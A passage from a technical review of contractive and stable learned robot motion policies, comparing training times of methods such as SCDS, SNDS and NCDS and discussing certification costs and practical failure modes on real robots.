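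Shen and colleagues also tested Stable-BC, which penalises eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the robot and policy together so that small errors shrink. Stable-BC earned the highest reward in a low-dimensional task in which a robot crosses an intersection in front of another vehicle. After two demonstrations, it scored 10.66, against 8.99 for DeCIL and 6.95 for behaviour cloning. After 50, the scores were much closer, at 14.88, 14.53 and 14.05 respectively. In the manipulation tasks, which have more state variables, Stable-BC did about as well as behaviour cloning. Shen and colleagues argue that the Jacobian penalty becomes hard to compute in these tasks.

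## How much longer does training take with a guarantee?

Behaviour cloning was the fastest method to train in the SCDS experiments, but it recovered worst from unfamiliar starts. Abyaneh and colleagues timed each method on a server with one NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card. They used the same data and number of epochs throughout, and tuned each method's hyperparameters for accuracy. They ran SCDS with both the continuous-time and the discrete-time REN. The table gives training times in seconds.

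| Method | LASA-2D | LASA-4D | Robomimic-6D | Robomimic-14D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 57.2 ± 10.1 | 62.9 ± 12.5 | 91.5 ± 17.4 | 103.0 ± 36.5 |
| SNDS | 156.8 ± 14.1 | 372.5 ± 22.8 | 435.2 ± 17.9 | 882.2 ± 45.7 |
| SDS-EF | 417.1 ± 18.7 | 658.8 ± 27.2 | 825.7 ± 59.9 | 1150.2 ± 94.5 |
| SCDS, discrete | 381.9 ± 32.6 | 509.0 ± 18.2 | 610.5 ± 36.3 | 857.4 ± 64.6 |
| SCDS, continuous | 1794.7 ± 92.8 | 1767.2 ± 94.6 | 2190.2 ± 43.2 | 2711.1 ± 173.5 |

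Continuous SCDS took about 30 minutes on LASA-2D and 45 minutes on Robomimic-14D, while behaviour cloning always took less than two minutes. Discrete SCDS took between 6 and 14 minutes. Dividing the SCDS times by those of the baselines gives these ratios:

| Ratio of training times | LASA-2D | LASA-4D | Robomimic-6D | Robomimic-14D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous SCDS to behaviour cloning | 31.4 | 28.1 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
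| Continuous SCDS to SNDS | 11.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Continuous SCDS to SDS-EF | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Discrete SCDS to behaviour cloning | 6.7 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Discrete SCDS to SNDS | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| Discrete SCDS to SDS-EF | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Discrete SCDS trained faster than SDS-EF on all four data sets, although the reported spreads overlap on LASA-2D. At 14 dimensions, it took about as long to train as SNDS. A contractive policy therefore does not have to take longer to train than a stable one.

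Both versions of SCDS have a contractive latent model, but the continuous version took 3.2 to 4.7 times as long to train as the discrete one. If their networks are of similar size, at least two thirds of the continuous version's training time is not needed for contraction. However, a user who chooses the discrete version for its speed cannot assume that it is equally accurate, because Abyaneh and colleagues used the continuous version for most of their experiments and give no separate errors for the discrete one.

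They also write that the difference in cost shrinks in higher dimensions, which is true of the ratio to the stable baselines but not of the difference in seconds. Between LASA-2D and Robomimic-14D, the training time of continuous SCDS fell from 11.4 to 3.1 times that of SNDS, but the difference grew from 1,638 to 1,829 seconds. For discrete SCDS, the ratio to behaviour cloning rose.

LASA and Robomimic differ in the number and length of their demonstrations as well as in dimension, so the effect of dimension is easier to see within LASA. The four-dimensional version of LASA adds velocities to the same planar motions. SNDS took 2.4 times as long to train on this version as on the planar one, while the training time for continuous SCDS hardly changed.

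SCDS learns a separate policy for each motion, so the differences in training time add up when a project needs many policies. Stölzle and colleagues trained every model three times per data set, from different random initial weights, to measure how much the results vary. If the LASA-2D times above are for a single motion, doing the same for all 30 LASA motions would take about 45 hours with continuous SCDS, 9.5 hours with discrete SCDS and 1.4 hours with behaviour cloning.

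### How many epochs does each method need?

Every method ran for the same number of epochs, so the ratios compare training time per epoch. The time needed to reach a given accuracy also depends on how many epochs a method needs. Abyaneh and colleagues state that continuous SCDS typically needs less than half as many epochs for the same performance, but they do not show a learning curve or give the number of epochs.

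If we take the claim at face value and halve the times for continuous SCDS, we get:

| Continuous SCDS with half the epochs | LASA-2D | LASA-4D | Robomimic-6D | Robomimic-14D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 897 s | 884 s | 1,095 s | 1,356 s |
| Ratio to behaviour cloning | 15.7 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| Ratio to SNDS | 5.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Ratio to SDS-EF | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The true times would be somewhat lower, since the claim is "less than half" the epochs. Continuous SCDS would need to cut its epochs to 42% of the full number to match the training time of SDS-EF at 14 dimensions, which is consistent with the claim. It would need to cut them to 9% to match SNDS on LASA-2D, and to about 3% to 4% to match behaviour cloning. With half the epochs, continuous SCDS would still take 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as discrete SCDS with the full number.

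"The same performance" is also ambiguous. From demonstrated starting points, all the methods reached similar errors on LASA, so one could count the epochs each needs to reach the same error. From unfamiliar starting points, the squared error of behaviour cloning on LASA-2D was 27 times that of SCDS. More epochs might never close that gap, in which case a ratio of epochs would be meaningless.

Two methods trained for the same number of epochs can also make different numbers of parameter updates. A LASA motion has seven demonstrations with 1,000 samples each. A method that fits velocities in batches of 100 samples therefore makes 70 updates per epoch. A method that rolls out the policy once from each demonstrated start and updates after each rollout makes seven.

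The same problem makes epoch counts hard to compare between papers. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports training a neural ODE, a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network, for 50,000 steps with a batch size of 16. The model learns periodic letter shapes from up to three demonstrations, each resampled to 10,000 points. With three demonstrations, training lasts about 27 epochs if each batch item is a single point, but about 267,000 if each is a whole demonstration.

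Learning curves would show whether the SCDS claim is true. *ODE Policy* (2026) reports them for LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. Its policy integrates a differential equation over the robot's physical time, whereas diffusion and flow policies integrate over an artificial time to produce each action. After one epoch, the ODE policy succeeded in 79.2% of episodes, nearly twice the rate of the best baseline. It passed 85% after two epochs, about a tenth of the number the flow and diffusion policies needed, and it still had the highest success rate after 100 epochs.

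*ODE Policy* attributes this advantage to the differential equation. Model size does not explain it. The smallest ODE policy, with 1.5 million parameters outside the image encoder, reached 92.5% after ten epochs, while a flow-matching policy with 48 million never exceeded 87.5%.

Continuous SCDS also produces its motion by solving a differential equation over the robot's time. If it needs fewer epochs than the baselines, this formulation could explain the difference without any contribution from contraction. The LIBERO result comes from much larger policies that receive camera images, so it makes this explanation plausible but does not confirm it. Those curves measure training in epochs, so they do not show which policy would finish training in the least time.

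### What would isolate the price of contraction?

The timings don't show how much training time the guarantee alone adds, because SCDS and its baselines differ in too many other ways. SCDS trains on rollouts and uses only recorded states, while the baselines fit velocities. Abyaneh and colleagues attribute SCDS's long training time in low dimensions to the lack of velocity data rather than to contraction.

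The networks also differ in size. For planar motions, the behaviour cloning network has four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 199,000 parameters. The SNDS policy network has three of these layers, or about 133,000 parameters, and a small second network represents its Lyapunov function. Behaviour cloning trained 2.7 times as fast as SNDS on LASA-2D despite its larger policy network, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to training time.

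The test that replaced the REN with an ordinary recurrent network came closest to a fair comparison, because the rest of the policy stayed the same. Abyaneh and colleagues report how the two versions' rollouts behaved, but not how long either version took to train.

A suitable experiment would train the SCDS architecture twice, with the same latent dimension, neurons, coupling layers, soft-DTW loss, horizon, batches and graphics card. The first run would compute the latent model's matrices A, B, C and D from the free parameters X, X_M, Y and U, so that the model always contracts. In the second, gradient descent would adjust A, B, C and D directly, with D still zero on and above its diagonal so that the neurons can be evaluated in the same order. Both runs should use a solver with fixed steps. An adaptive solver takes more steps when the motion changes quickly, so the difference in training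 time would depend on the motions the two models learned as well as on the guarantee.

An experimenter would train the model with and without contraction from several random initialisations, recording the seconds per update and the number of updates needed to reach a fixed error. Multiplying these two numbers gives the training time, and the ratio of the time with contraction to the time without it shows how much contraction slows or speeds up training. If contraction made each update 20% slower but reduced the number of updates by 30%, training would take 16% less time (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). The experimenter should measure the error separately for demonstrated and unfamiliar starts, because the unrestricted model may reach the target only from the demonstrated ones.

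Two more runs would show what accounts for the rest of the time. Training a latent model that is stable but not necessarily contractive, such as an ordinary network with Manek and Kolter's correction, would separate the training time added by contraction from that added by stability. Training the behaviour cloning network on rollouts with the soft-DTW loss would show how much of the difference comes from the training method.

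### Comparisons within a single model

*Stable Robot Motions on Manifolds* (2025) measures part of the extra training time that a stability guarantee requires. The paper trains neural ODEs for motions on curved spaces, such as the space of orientations, and compares its basic model with a version that has a Lyapunov constraint. Computing the gradients of a rollout with 100 time steps took a median of 0.18 seconds for the basic model and 0.85 seconds for the constrained one, which is 4.7 times as long.

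Training time also depends on how the stable model is trained. On five LASA shapes transferred to a curved space, training it directly took a median of 364 seconds. Training it in three stages, which uses the basic model's gradients because they are faster to compute, took 135 seconds and reached a similar loss (0.11 against 0.14). The paper reports a typical speed-up of 1.99, lower than the 2.7 ratio of the two medians, probably because it is the median of speed-ups calculated for each run or shape. Training times varied widely, with the middle half of the direct runs taking between 207 and 502 seconds.

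There is no equivalent measurement for a contractive motion policy. *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, by Abyaneh and colleagues, adds a contraction penalty to existing diffusion policies and describes the extra computation as minimal in its abstract. But that penalty does not make the robot's motion contract, so the extra computation it requires is a poor guide to how much SCDS needs for a guarantee.

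*R2DN* (2025) compares the discrete-time REN with a modified version that replaces the REN's layer of interdependent neurons with an ordinary feedforward network whose output never changes by more than its input. Both are contractive by construction. With similar parameter counts and the same RTX 5090 graphics card, the modified version trained significantly faster and reached similar losses on most tasks. It did slightly worse at modelling the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft and at one image classification task, but better at estimating the state of a chemical reaction.

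The time savings were largest in tasks where each epoch included long simulations, and smaller where the model was only trained to predict one step ahead. SCDS also trains on simulated trajectories, so it might benefit from the same replacement, though nobody has reported this for robot demonstrations. Like the comparison between the two versions of SCDS, this result suggests that training time depends heavily on how a model achieves contraction.

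### Training times of other stable methods

Agrawal and colleagues compared their composed version of LPV-DS with SNDS on two seven-joint motions, using a 2022 MacBook Pro with an M2 chip and 8 GB of memory. On the first motion, SNDS trained for 150 epochs in 72 seconds and had a mean squared error of 3.39. The composed method took 101 seconds, about 92 to fit the joints and 9 to combine them, and had an error of 2.76.

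On the second motion, SNDS failed to produce a stable policy after 150 epochs. It succeeded after 1,000 epochs, which took 560 seconds, with an error of 7.00. The composed method took 146 seconds and had an error of 0.37. An epoch of SNDS took about half a second in both cases, so its training time rose almost eightfold mainly because the second motion needed more epochs. This is a reason for caution about the SCDS timings, since any fixed number of epochs may be too few for one method and far more than another needs.

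Methods with small models can be much faster. Freitag and colleagues fitted plain LPV-DS, as a baseline, to all their demonstrations at once. This took an average of 8.3 seconds on a small planar data set, 17.5 seconds on a larger one and 17.8 seconds in three dimensions. LPV-DS guarantees stability, yet it took less time than the 57 seconds behaviour cloning needed on LASA-2D without a guarantee. Freitag and colleagues used different data and do not name their hardware, so the comparison shows only that a guarantee need not make training slow.

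Their averages also leave out failures, and this baseline succeeded in only 19% to 28% of cases. Keeping the Gaussian clusters from earlier fits and recomputing only the linear policies did not help, and in three dimensions it raised the average time to 251 seconds.

Chaining, which switches between a sequence of policies, does most of its computation in advance. Its faster version took an average of 4.2 seconds to prepare, then 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for each new pair of start and goal. If the robot has many tasks in the same workspace, the average computation time per task is very small, whereas SCDS would need a new training run for each motion.

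## Where does the extra computation come from, and what reduces it?

In SCDS, the extra training time probably comes mostly from computing rollouts, while the algebra that guarantees contraction adds little. NCDS computes an integral for every velocity. Polynomial methods solve large matrix problems, and methods that check a certificate also take time to run the check.

### Rollouts run one step at a time

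The classical Runge–Kutta method evaluates the policy four times per step, so a 50-step rollout takes about 200 network evaluations. For a LASA motion, one rollout from each of the seven demonstrated starts takes about 1,400 evaluations in total. Behaviour cloning takes 7,000 per epoch, one for each recorded state. But a graphics card can process many recorded states at once, whereas it must compute the steps of a rollout one after another. The backward pass through a rollout, which computes the gradients, is also sequential.

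A discrete-time model needs only one evaluation per step. If continuous SCDS used a solver with four evaluations per step, this alone could make it up to four times slower. The measured slowdown was 3.2 to 4.7 times.

Shorter rollouts also reduce computation, because the number of sequential steps is proportional to the horizon. Using 50 steps instead of the 1,000 samples in a LASA demonstration makes a rollout 20 times shorter. For motions that need a long horizon, Abyaneh and colleagues suggest more advanced solvers and a reduced solver tolerance. They presumably mean a looser tolerance, because a smaller one makes an adaptive solver take more steps.

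To compute gradients, the training program also needs the states along each rollout. It can store them all, or save memory by integrating the equation backwards from the final state to recover them. Abyaneh and colleagues write that discrete SCDS needs more memory because its stored record grows with the horizon. The extra memory hardly matters for short rollouts. Storing 64 latent coordinates and 100 neuron values per step, at four bytes each, takes about 33 kilobytes for 50 steps, or a few times that with intermediate results.

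Recovering the states by solving backwards in time is risky for a contractive model, because rollouts that converge forwards in time diverge backwards. If a latent component decays at a rate of 18.6, the highest reported for SCDS, an error in it grows about 120 million times when the solver runs backwards over one unit of time, so rounding errors can ruin the result. Storing the state at 50 points and restarting the backward pass at each one reduces this growth to a factor of about 1.45 between points.

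### Neurons that depend on one another

A single policy evaluation can also be slow. In the continuous-time REN, each neuron depends on the ones before it, so a model with 100 neurons performs 100 small operations in sequence, and a rollout with 200 evaluations performs 20,000. The behaviour cloning network has only five layers to evaluate in order. The REN's sequential evaluation probably explains why SCDS took so much longer to train with more neurons.

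Guaranteeing contraction adds little computation if the program calculates the REN's matrices from the free parameters once per update. With 64 latent coordinates and 100 neurons, the largest product, XᵀX, takes about 4.4 million multiplications, compared with about 31 million for the 1,400 evaluations. A graphics card can also compute XᵀX in one parallel operation, so the guarantee probably accounts for only a small part of the training time.

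If D is a full matrix, the program must instead solve for all the neurons together by iteration at every step. *R2DN* avoids this in discrete time by setting D to zero and using a feedforward network φ. The layers of φ still run in order, but each needs only one matrix multiplication, however many neurons it has.

Since φ never enlarges a gap, limiting the linear part of the model is enough to make it contract. With one latent variable, the model is

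z_{t+1} = a·z_t + b·φ(c·z_t).

Each step multiplies the gap between two rollouts by at most |a| + |bc|, so the model contracts if this sum is below 1. For example, if a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the gap shrinks by at least 10% per step. The matrices in the general construction always satisfy a similar condition. This condition restricts the model less than it may seem, because training adjusts the linear part and φ together.

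*R2DN* reports training and running times up to ten times shorter than with a REN. Discrete SCDS took 382 seconds to train on LASA-2D, so a tenfold reduction would bring it to 38 seconds, less than behaviour cloning's 57. The actual reduction would be smaller, because training SCDS also involves computing its coupling layers and the soft-DTW loss.

### Computing all the time steps together

A rollout can also be computed without going through the steps in order. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method called DEER, which starts with a guess for all T states at once. If the model is s_t = F(s_{t−1}), the guess has an error, or residual, of s_t − F(s_{t−1}) at each step. DEER replaces F with its linear approximation around the current guess, solves the resulting linear model exactly, and uses the solution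 as the next guess.

The linear model is easy to solve in parallel because two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one linear step. The computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. For 1,024 steps, this takes about ten rounds in each direction instead of 1,024 sequential steps.

The saving depends on how many guesses DEER needs, and contraction keeps this number low. Suppose that after k steps the gap between two rollouts is at most α·e^(λk) times its initial size, with λ < 0. If no residual exceeds r, the guess is within α·r/(1 − e^λ) of the true rollout at every step. With α = 1, λ = −0.1 and r = 0.001, the error is at most about 0.011, however long the rollout is. In a model where gaps grow at λ = 0.1, an error of 0.001 in the first state can grow about 20,000-fold over the next 99 steps, even if all the later residuals are zero.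 Small residuals are then a poor indicator of how close the guess is to the true rollout.

Gonzalez and colleagues prove a matching result about the optimisation problem DEER solves. The problem's conditioning affects how quickly the guesses improve, and it depends on the model's largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run growth rate of tiny gaps between trajectories. If the exponent is negative, the conditioning stays bounded as T grows, and computing the rollout takes at most order (log T)² time. If it is positive, the conditioning worsens exponentially with T. The bound also contains an overshoot constant α, so a contractive model may still need many guesses if α is large.

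*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, a 2026 guide, tests this prediction on a family of recurrent networks by varying the Lyapunov exponent and the sequence length. The number of guesses rises sharply exactly where the networks change from predictable to chaotic.

A REN contracts for every setting of its parameters, so it stays predictable throughout training, whereas an ordinary recurrent network can become chaotic partway through. A contractive model could train faster than an unconstrained one with this method, though these experiments do not involve robot policies.

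For SCDS, the gain from the parallel method would depend on the horizon. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, (log T)² is about 99 for 1,000 steps but 32 for 50 steps, so current SCDS rollouts may be too short to benefit. The parallel method also needs more operations in total. With 64 latent coordinates, combining two steps requires multiplying two 64-by-64 matrices, which takes 64 times as many operations as multiplying one of them by a vector.

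### The cost of integrating a Jacobian

NCDS is slow on the running robot as well as during training, because each velocity requires an integral of a matrix-valued network. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues measured the average time for one integration step, in milliseconds:

| Dimensions of the robot's state | 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCDS applied directly | 1.23 | – | 40.9 | – |
| NCDS with encoder and decoder | – | 10.6 | 20.2 | 121.0 |

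By these figures, the direct version is 33 times slower in eight dimensions than in two, although the paper's text gives a factor of 40. The larger network explains little of this slowdown. Its output grows from 4 numbers to 64, but with the two hidden layers of 500 units that the paper describes, its total number of weights grows only 13%, from about 253,000 to 286,000. A more likely cause is that the adaptive solver evaluates the network at many more points along the line.

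Compressing the state into a smaller latent space halved the computation time in eight dimensions. A two-dimensional policy takes 1.23 ms on its own. If the latent policy is also two-dimensional and takes the same time, the encoder and decoder account for almost all of the remaining 20.2 ms. The total time is roughly proportional to the number of robot coordinates, at 2.5 to 3.5 ms each, as would be expected if the program computes the decoder's Jacobian one row at a time.

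The robot needs only the product of the Jacobian and the latent velocity, Dμ(z)·z', which forward-mode automatic differentiation computes in a single pass through the decoder, without building the whole Jacobian. If computing the Jacobian is the bottleneck, this would remove most of the growth in computation with dimension.

At 121 ms per step, the policy can update its plan about eight times a second, and at 20.2 ms about 50 times. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that NCDS may not run in real time but report no trouble controlling a physical arm. They also warn that the adaptive solver's computation time varies, which makes it harder to guarantee an update rate. They still recommend adaptive steps because the method was unreliable without them.

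Using a fixed set of sampling points could make the computation time predictable. Evaluating the network at one point on the line does not require the results from the others, so a graphics card can evaluate all the points at once. Eight-point Gauss–Legendre quadrature, for example, is exact if K varies along the line as a polynomial of degree up to 15. Its weights are positive and sum to one, so the weighted average of K still has no eigenvalue above −ε. With v₀ = 0, the policy therefore still converges exponentially to x₀ even where the quadrature is inaccurate.

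ELCD avoids the integral by computing the velocity directly as A(x)·(x − x*). This takes one evaluation of its networks, whereas a single step of the Dormand–Prince solver that NCDS uses takes at least six. ELCD's networks still output d-by-d matrices, but the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of solver steps.

### Polynomial constraints in high dimensions

Sum-of-squares methods do not need rollouts, but their constraints grow quickly with the dimension. To prove that a polynomial of degree six is never negative, a solver writes it as bᵀGb, where b contains all products of the variables up to degree three, and searches for a matrix G ⪰ 0. With n variables, b has (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/6 entries, so G is 10-by-10 for two variables and 680-by-680 for fourteen.

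A contraction condition is harder to check because it concerns an n-by-n matrix at every state instead of a single number. G therefore has n times as many rows and columns, or 20 of each for two variables and 9,520 for fourteen. The solver also has to match the coefficients on both sides, which takes 84 equations for two variables and about 4.1 million for fourteen. A standard interior-point solver builds a matrix with one row and one column per equation. For fourteen variables, storing this matrix in full would take about 130 terabytes.

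PLYDS keeps its matrices small by including only powers of single coordinates in b, not products of different coordinates. With the usual settings, G then has side 4n + 1, which is 57 for fourteen variables. If b also included every product up to the same degree, the side would be 3,060.

Reducing the computation this way restricts the policy. Suppose V = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² and the first velocity component contains the term x₂x₃. Then V' contains 2x₁x₂x₃, which no product of two entries of b can produce. Unless the other velocity components cancel this term, the solver has to exclude x₂x₃ from the first component.

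PLYDS is fast on small problems. For three-dimensional motions, Abyaneh and Lin report computation times, without units, of 21.4 for PLYDS on an ordinary processor and 38.9 for behaviour cloning on a graphics card. SEDS took 277, LPV-DS 335 and SDS-EF 716. The same table lists identical errors for these last three methods on each of the three motions, so at least some of its entries are probably copying mistakes.

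### Checking a certificate by sampling

Neural networks can represent more complicated Lyapunov functions than low-degree polynomials can, but the Lyapunov conditions then need a separate check. In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) train three networks together: the policy f, a Lyapunov function V and a barrier function B. B must be at most zero at the permitted starting states and positive inside obstacles, and it must not increase along rollouts where it is close to zero. These conditions prevent a rollout from a permitted starting state from entering an obstacle.

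The S²-NNDS method first fits f to the demonstrations. It then trains all three networks with penalties for violating the conditions at sampled states. After each round, it checks new random states for violations, adds any it finds to the training data, and trains again.

When the search finds no more violations, the method applies conformal prediction, a statistical test on fresh random states. Binny and colleagues require 99% confidence that at least 99% of the workspace satisfies the conditions. In the simplest case, 459 random states without a violation are enough, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just below 0.01. This number does not depend on the dimension, whereas a grid with a spacing of 0.01 from −1 to 1 along each axis has about 40,000 points in two dimensions and 64 trillion in six.

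The test takes little computation because it allows exceptions. Exceptions covering one percent of that planar region could form a disc with a radius of 0.11, and one percent of the corresponding cube could form a ball with a radius of 0.27. The robot might stop at a false goal inside the disc or ball, and many rollouts might pass through it. Binny and colleagues describe their guarantee as statistical and local, and they don't know the exact set of starts that lead to the goal.

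Binny and colleagues tested S²-NNDS on eight planar LASA motions with five demonstrations each and on a three-dimensional motion with ten, adding obstacles to the workspace. They compared it with ABC-DS, a sum-of-squares method that also learns barrier functions. ABC-DS produced no satisfactory result on two of the planar motions, where the demonstrations themselves were unsafe. On the other six, its solver always stopped at the limit of 100 iterations, and S²-NNDS had a lower squared error on four of them. The paper gives no training or verification times, so these results don't show which method is faster.

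### Checking every state in a region

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* covers every state in a region, not just a sample of states. The method bounds each entry of the contraction matrix over a whole box of states, then finds the largest eigenvalue possible within those bounds. For the quadrotor, which has ten state variables, checking every combination of extreme entries would take more than 10³⁰ tests. A theorem on interval matrices reduces this to 1,024, one for each way of assigning a plus or minus sign to the ten variables. Because reversing all the signs gives the same matrix, 512 would be enough.

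The way the program writes the condition also affects whether the check passes. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, it bounds x − x between −1 and 1, even though x − x is always 0. In one example from the paper, the usual form of the contraction condition gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which fails because it includes positive numbers. An equivalent form with fewer repeated variables gives a range from −5 to 0, which passes.

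Training took 644 seconds on an RTX 3070 graphics card, including 62 seconds of compilation. Each of the 10,479 training steps took about 56 ms. The program started with a region a hundredth as wide in each direction and enlarged it whenever the check succeeded. It also divided each region into 100 boxes by roll and pitch angle. If every step checked every box, the program performed about a billion eigenvalue tests for contraction alone.

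The resulting guarantee is fairly weak. The required contraction rate is 0.1 per second, and the eigenvalues of the metric lie between 1 and 50, so the gap after t seconds is at most √50·e^(−0.1t) times its initial size. This bound stays above the initial gap for almost 20 seconds. A stricter requirement would probably need more training or a smaller region.

For a motion policy learned from demonstrations, each box would need only four tests for a planar motion and 128 for a seven-joint arm. The number of boxes could be a greater problem, because dividing each of the seven joint ranges into ten parts would produce ten million boxes. The check would therefore be practical only if most of the states did not need dividing, as was the case for the quadrotor.

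## What can still go wrong on a real robot?

Even a certificate that covers every state in a region applies only to the equations used in the proof. On a real robot, the motors, the sensors, and nearby obstacles and people can each violate an assumption of that proof. Abyaneh and colleagues write in a figure caption of the SCDS paper that stability and contraction ensure safety when a policy is transferred to a real robot, but they report robot tests only in a simulator.

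### Delays between the plan and the arm

A program can integrate x' = f(x) from the starting state and send the resulting path to the low-level controller. The plan then contracts regardless of what the arm does, but it does not react if someone pushes the arm. Alternatively, the program can evaluate f at the measured state in every control cycle. The robot then reacts to pushes, and tracking errors act as a disturbance. If the velocity error never exceeds D, it moves the robot at most α·D/γ from its path.

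D is hard to know in advance because tracking errors usually grow with the speed of the motion. Suppose the policy is f(x) = Ax, where A has rows (−1, −5) and (5, −1). Its rollouts spiral into the goal, and it contracts at rate 1 per second with α = 1. If the arm's velocity v lags behind the command, so that v' = (f(x) − v)/τ, the robot still reaches the goal when τ is below 0.04 seconds. With a slower response, it spirals outwards. For a decay rate σ and a turning rate ω, the limit is τ = σ/ω², so a policy that turns quickly needs a fast controller.

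Bakker and colleagues point out that the arm's kinematics can also prevent it from reaching the goal. They convert hand velocities to joint velocities with damped inverse kinematics, which avoids huge joint speeds near awkward postures. If all directions have the same damping d, the hand moves at σ²/(σ² + d) times the commanded velocity, where σ now measures how strongly the joints can move the hand in that direction. When the arm is fully stretched, σ is zero in the direction of its base, so a command to move the hand straight back has no effect. Bakker and colleagues add a term that pulls the joints towards a home posture, which can free the arm.

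### Control cycles that are too long

A digital controller measures the state, computes a velocity and often holds that velocity until the next measurement. Each cycle then acts like an Euler step, so for x' = −γx, the robot overshoots if the cycle length h exceeds 1/γ and diverges if h exceeds 2/γ.

How short the cycle must be depends on both the contraction rate and how sharply f changes between states. Suppose f contracts at rate γ with α = 1, and its values at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. One cycle of length h then multiplies the squared gap between two robots by at most 1 − 2γh + L²h², so the gap shrinks if h < 2γ/L². In the spiral example, γ is 1 and L² is 26, so the cycle must be shorter than 77 milliseconds. Without the rotation, the limit would be two seconds. A neural network can have a large L in a small part of the workspace, and the robot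 may start to shake there even though it moves smoothly elsewhere.

Speeding up a policy also lowers the limit on cycle time. Bakker and colleagues multiply the velocity by a factor of up to 3, which cuts that limit to as little as a third. They warn that large factors can make the robot overshoot, and they cap the factor and the speed to reduce this risk.

Even with a slow sensor, the program can avoid this problem by integrating the policy in many small steps between measurements and sending the controller the resulting path instead of one constant velocity. If each arm follows its path, two robots keep converging however long the interval between measurements is.

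### Starting the plan again after a push

In SCDS, a push moves the arm but doesn't change the latent state z, so the controller pulls the arm back to the plan until the program encodes the arm's new state.

Re-encoding z from the robot's position in every control cycle creates a different policy, because each encoding discards whatever else z contained, including how far the motion had progressed. A robot that must first back out of a shelf would keep restarting that movement.

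The new policy can be unstable even if the latent system contracts. Let the latent system be linear, with a matrix whose rows are (1, −4) and (2, −3), and let the robot's position u be the first latent coordinate. Both eigenvalues have real part −1, so the system contracts. Encoding u = 1 gives z = (1, 0), and the plan is

u(t) = e^(−t)·(cos 2t + sin 2t).

Without re-encoding, the robot moves out to about 1.08, turns back and settles at the goal, zero. If the program re-encodes continuously, the second latent coordinate stays at zero and the motion becomes u' = u, which moves the robot away from the goal. Re-encoding every 0.2 time units multiplies the distance to the goal by 1.07 each time, so the robot still moves away, but re-encoding every 0.5 time units multiplies it by 0.84, so the robot converges to the goal.

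In general, the robot still converges if the interval T between encodings satisfies α·e^(−γT) < 1, where α is the overshoot constant for the robot's state. The same condition applies to a policy whose task changes during the motion. SCDS training does not calculate α, so the user does not know how long to wait between encodings. Re-encoding only after a large push would at least keep the restarts rare.

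Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues re-encode the robot's state in every cycle of NCDS. This is harmless while the state stays on the surface of states that the decoder can produce, because each of them corresponds to exactly one latent state.

### Orientations that cannot all reach the goal

No continuous policy can bring a freely turning joint to its target from every starting angle, and Bhat and Bernstein proved in 2000 that rotations in three dimensions have the same limit. The orientations in one full turn about an axis form a loop. A continuous policy that brought all of them to the goal would shrink this loop to a point, but no continuous deformation can shrink a single full turn to a point. For a continuous policy on rotations, "globally stable" can therefore mean at most "from almost every orientation".

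NCDS avoids the problem by excluding rotations of 180 degrees. Near 180 degrees, a small measurement error can reverse the rotation vector and therefore the commanded direction.

In the printed NCDS algorithm, the angle is measured between the hand's frame and the reference frame. On many arms, a gripper that points straight down is rotated exactly 180 degrees from the base frame, so an ordinary grasping pose can lie on this boundary. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026) instead measures orientation relative to the goal, which puts the boundary as far from the goal as possible.

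Quaternions, which describe an orientation with four numbers, avoid the jump, but each orientation corresponds to two quaternions, q and −q. If the policy treats only one as the goal, a hand that is 10 degrees from its target may turn 350 degrees the other way and twist its cables. A policy that controls joint angles avoids these problems if every joint has end stops, because the permitted joint angles then form a box with no loops.

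### Steering around obstacles

A policy can converge and still drive the arm into a table. Bakker and colleagues note that even if the demonstrations avoid static objects, the learned policy may hit them when it starts from a different position.

Modulation corrects the policy's velocity f(x) near an obstacle. It splits f(x) into a part along the line from a reference point inside the obstacle to the robot and a part parallel to the surface. It multiplies the first by 1 − 1/Γ and the second by 1 + 1/Γ, where Γ(x) equals 1 on the obstacle's surface and grows with distance. At Γ = 2, the robot approaches at half its original speed and moves sideways at one and a half times its original speed. At the surface, the approach speed is zero. If the policy heads straight for the reference point, there is no sideways part, and the robot stops in front of the obstacle.

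*Diffeomorphic Obstacle Avoidance for Contractive Dynamical Systems via Implicit Representations* instead uses an invertible map ψ that shifts states towards the obstacle, with larger shifts for closer states. The robot at state y moves with velocity J⁻¹·f(ψ(y)), where J is the Jacobian of ψ. For a flat wall, ψ could turn a distance of y centimetres into √(y² − 400). The robot then approaches the wall at 60% of the policy's speed when it is 25 cm away, slows to about 30% at 21 cm, and stops approaching at 20 cm. Its motion parallel to the wall is unaffected.

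Neither approach can preserve contraction across the whole free space around an obstacle, although both are claimed to. If a continuous policy brought every starting state on a ring around an obstacle in the plane to the goal without a collision, it would shrink the ring to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible. Some rollouts must therefore get stuck, and rollouts on either side of them separate by the width of the obstacle, however close together they started, so no single overshoot constant can bound how much their initial distance grows. In the wall example, the metric fails at the 20 cm line, because J grows without limit as the robot approaches it.

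The diffeomorphic method did well in a test with 40 rollouts of a planar LASA motion per obstacle. The table compares two versions of the method with older methods. SDC applies the whole change of coordinates, and SDDC transforms only the velocity. Lower values are better in the first two columns.

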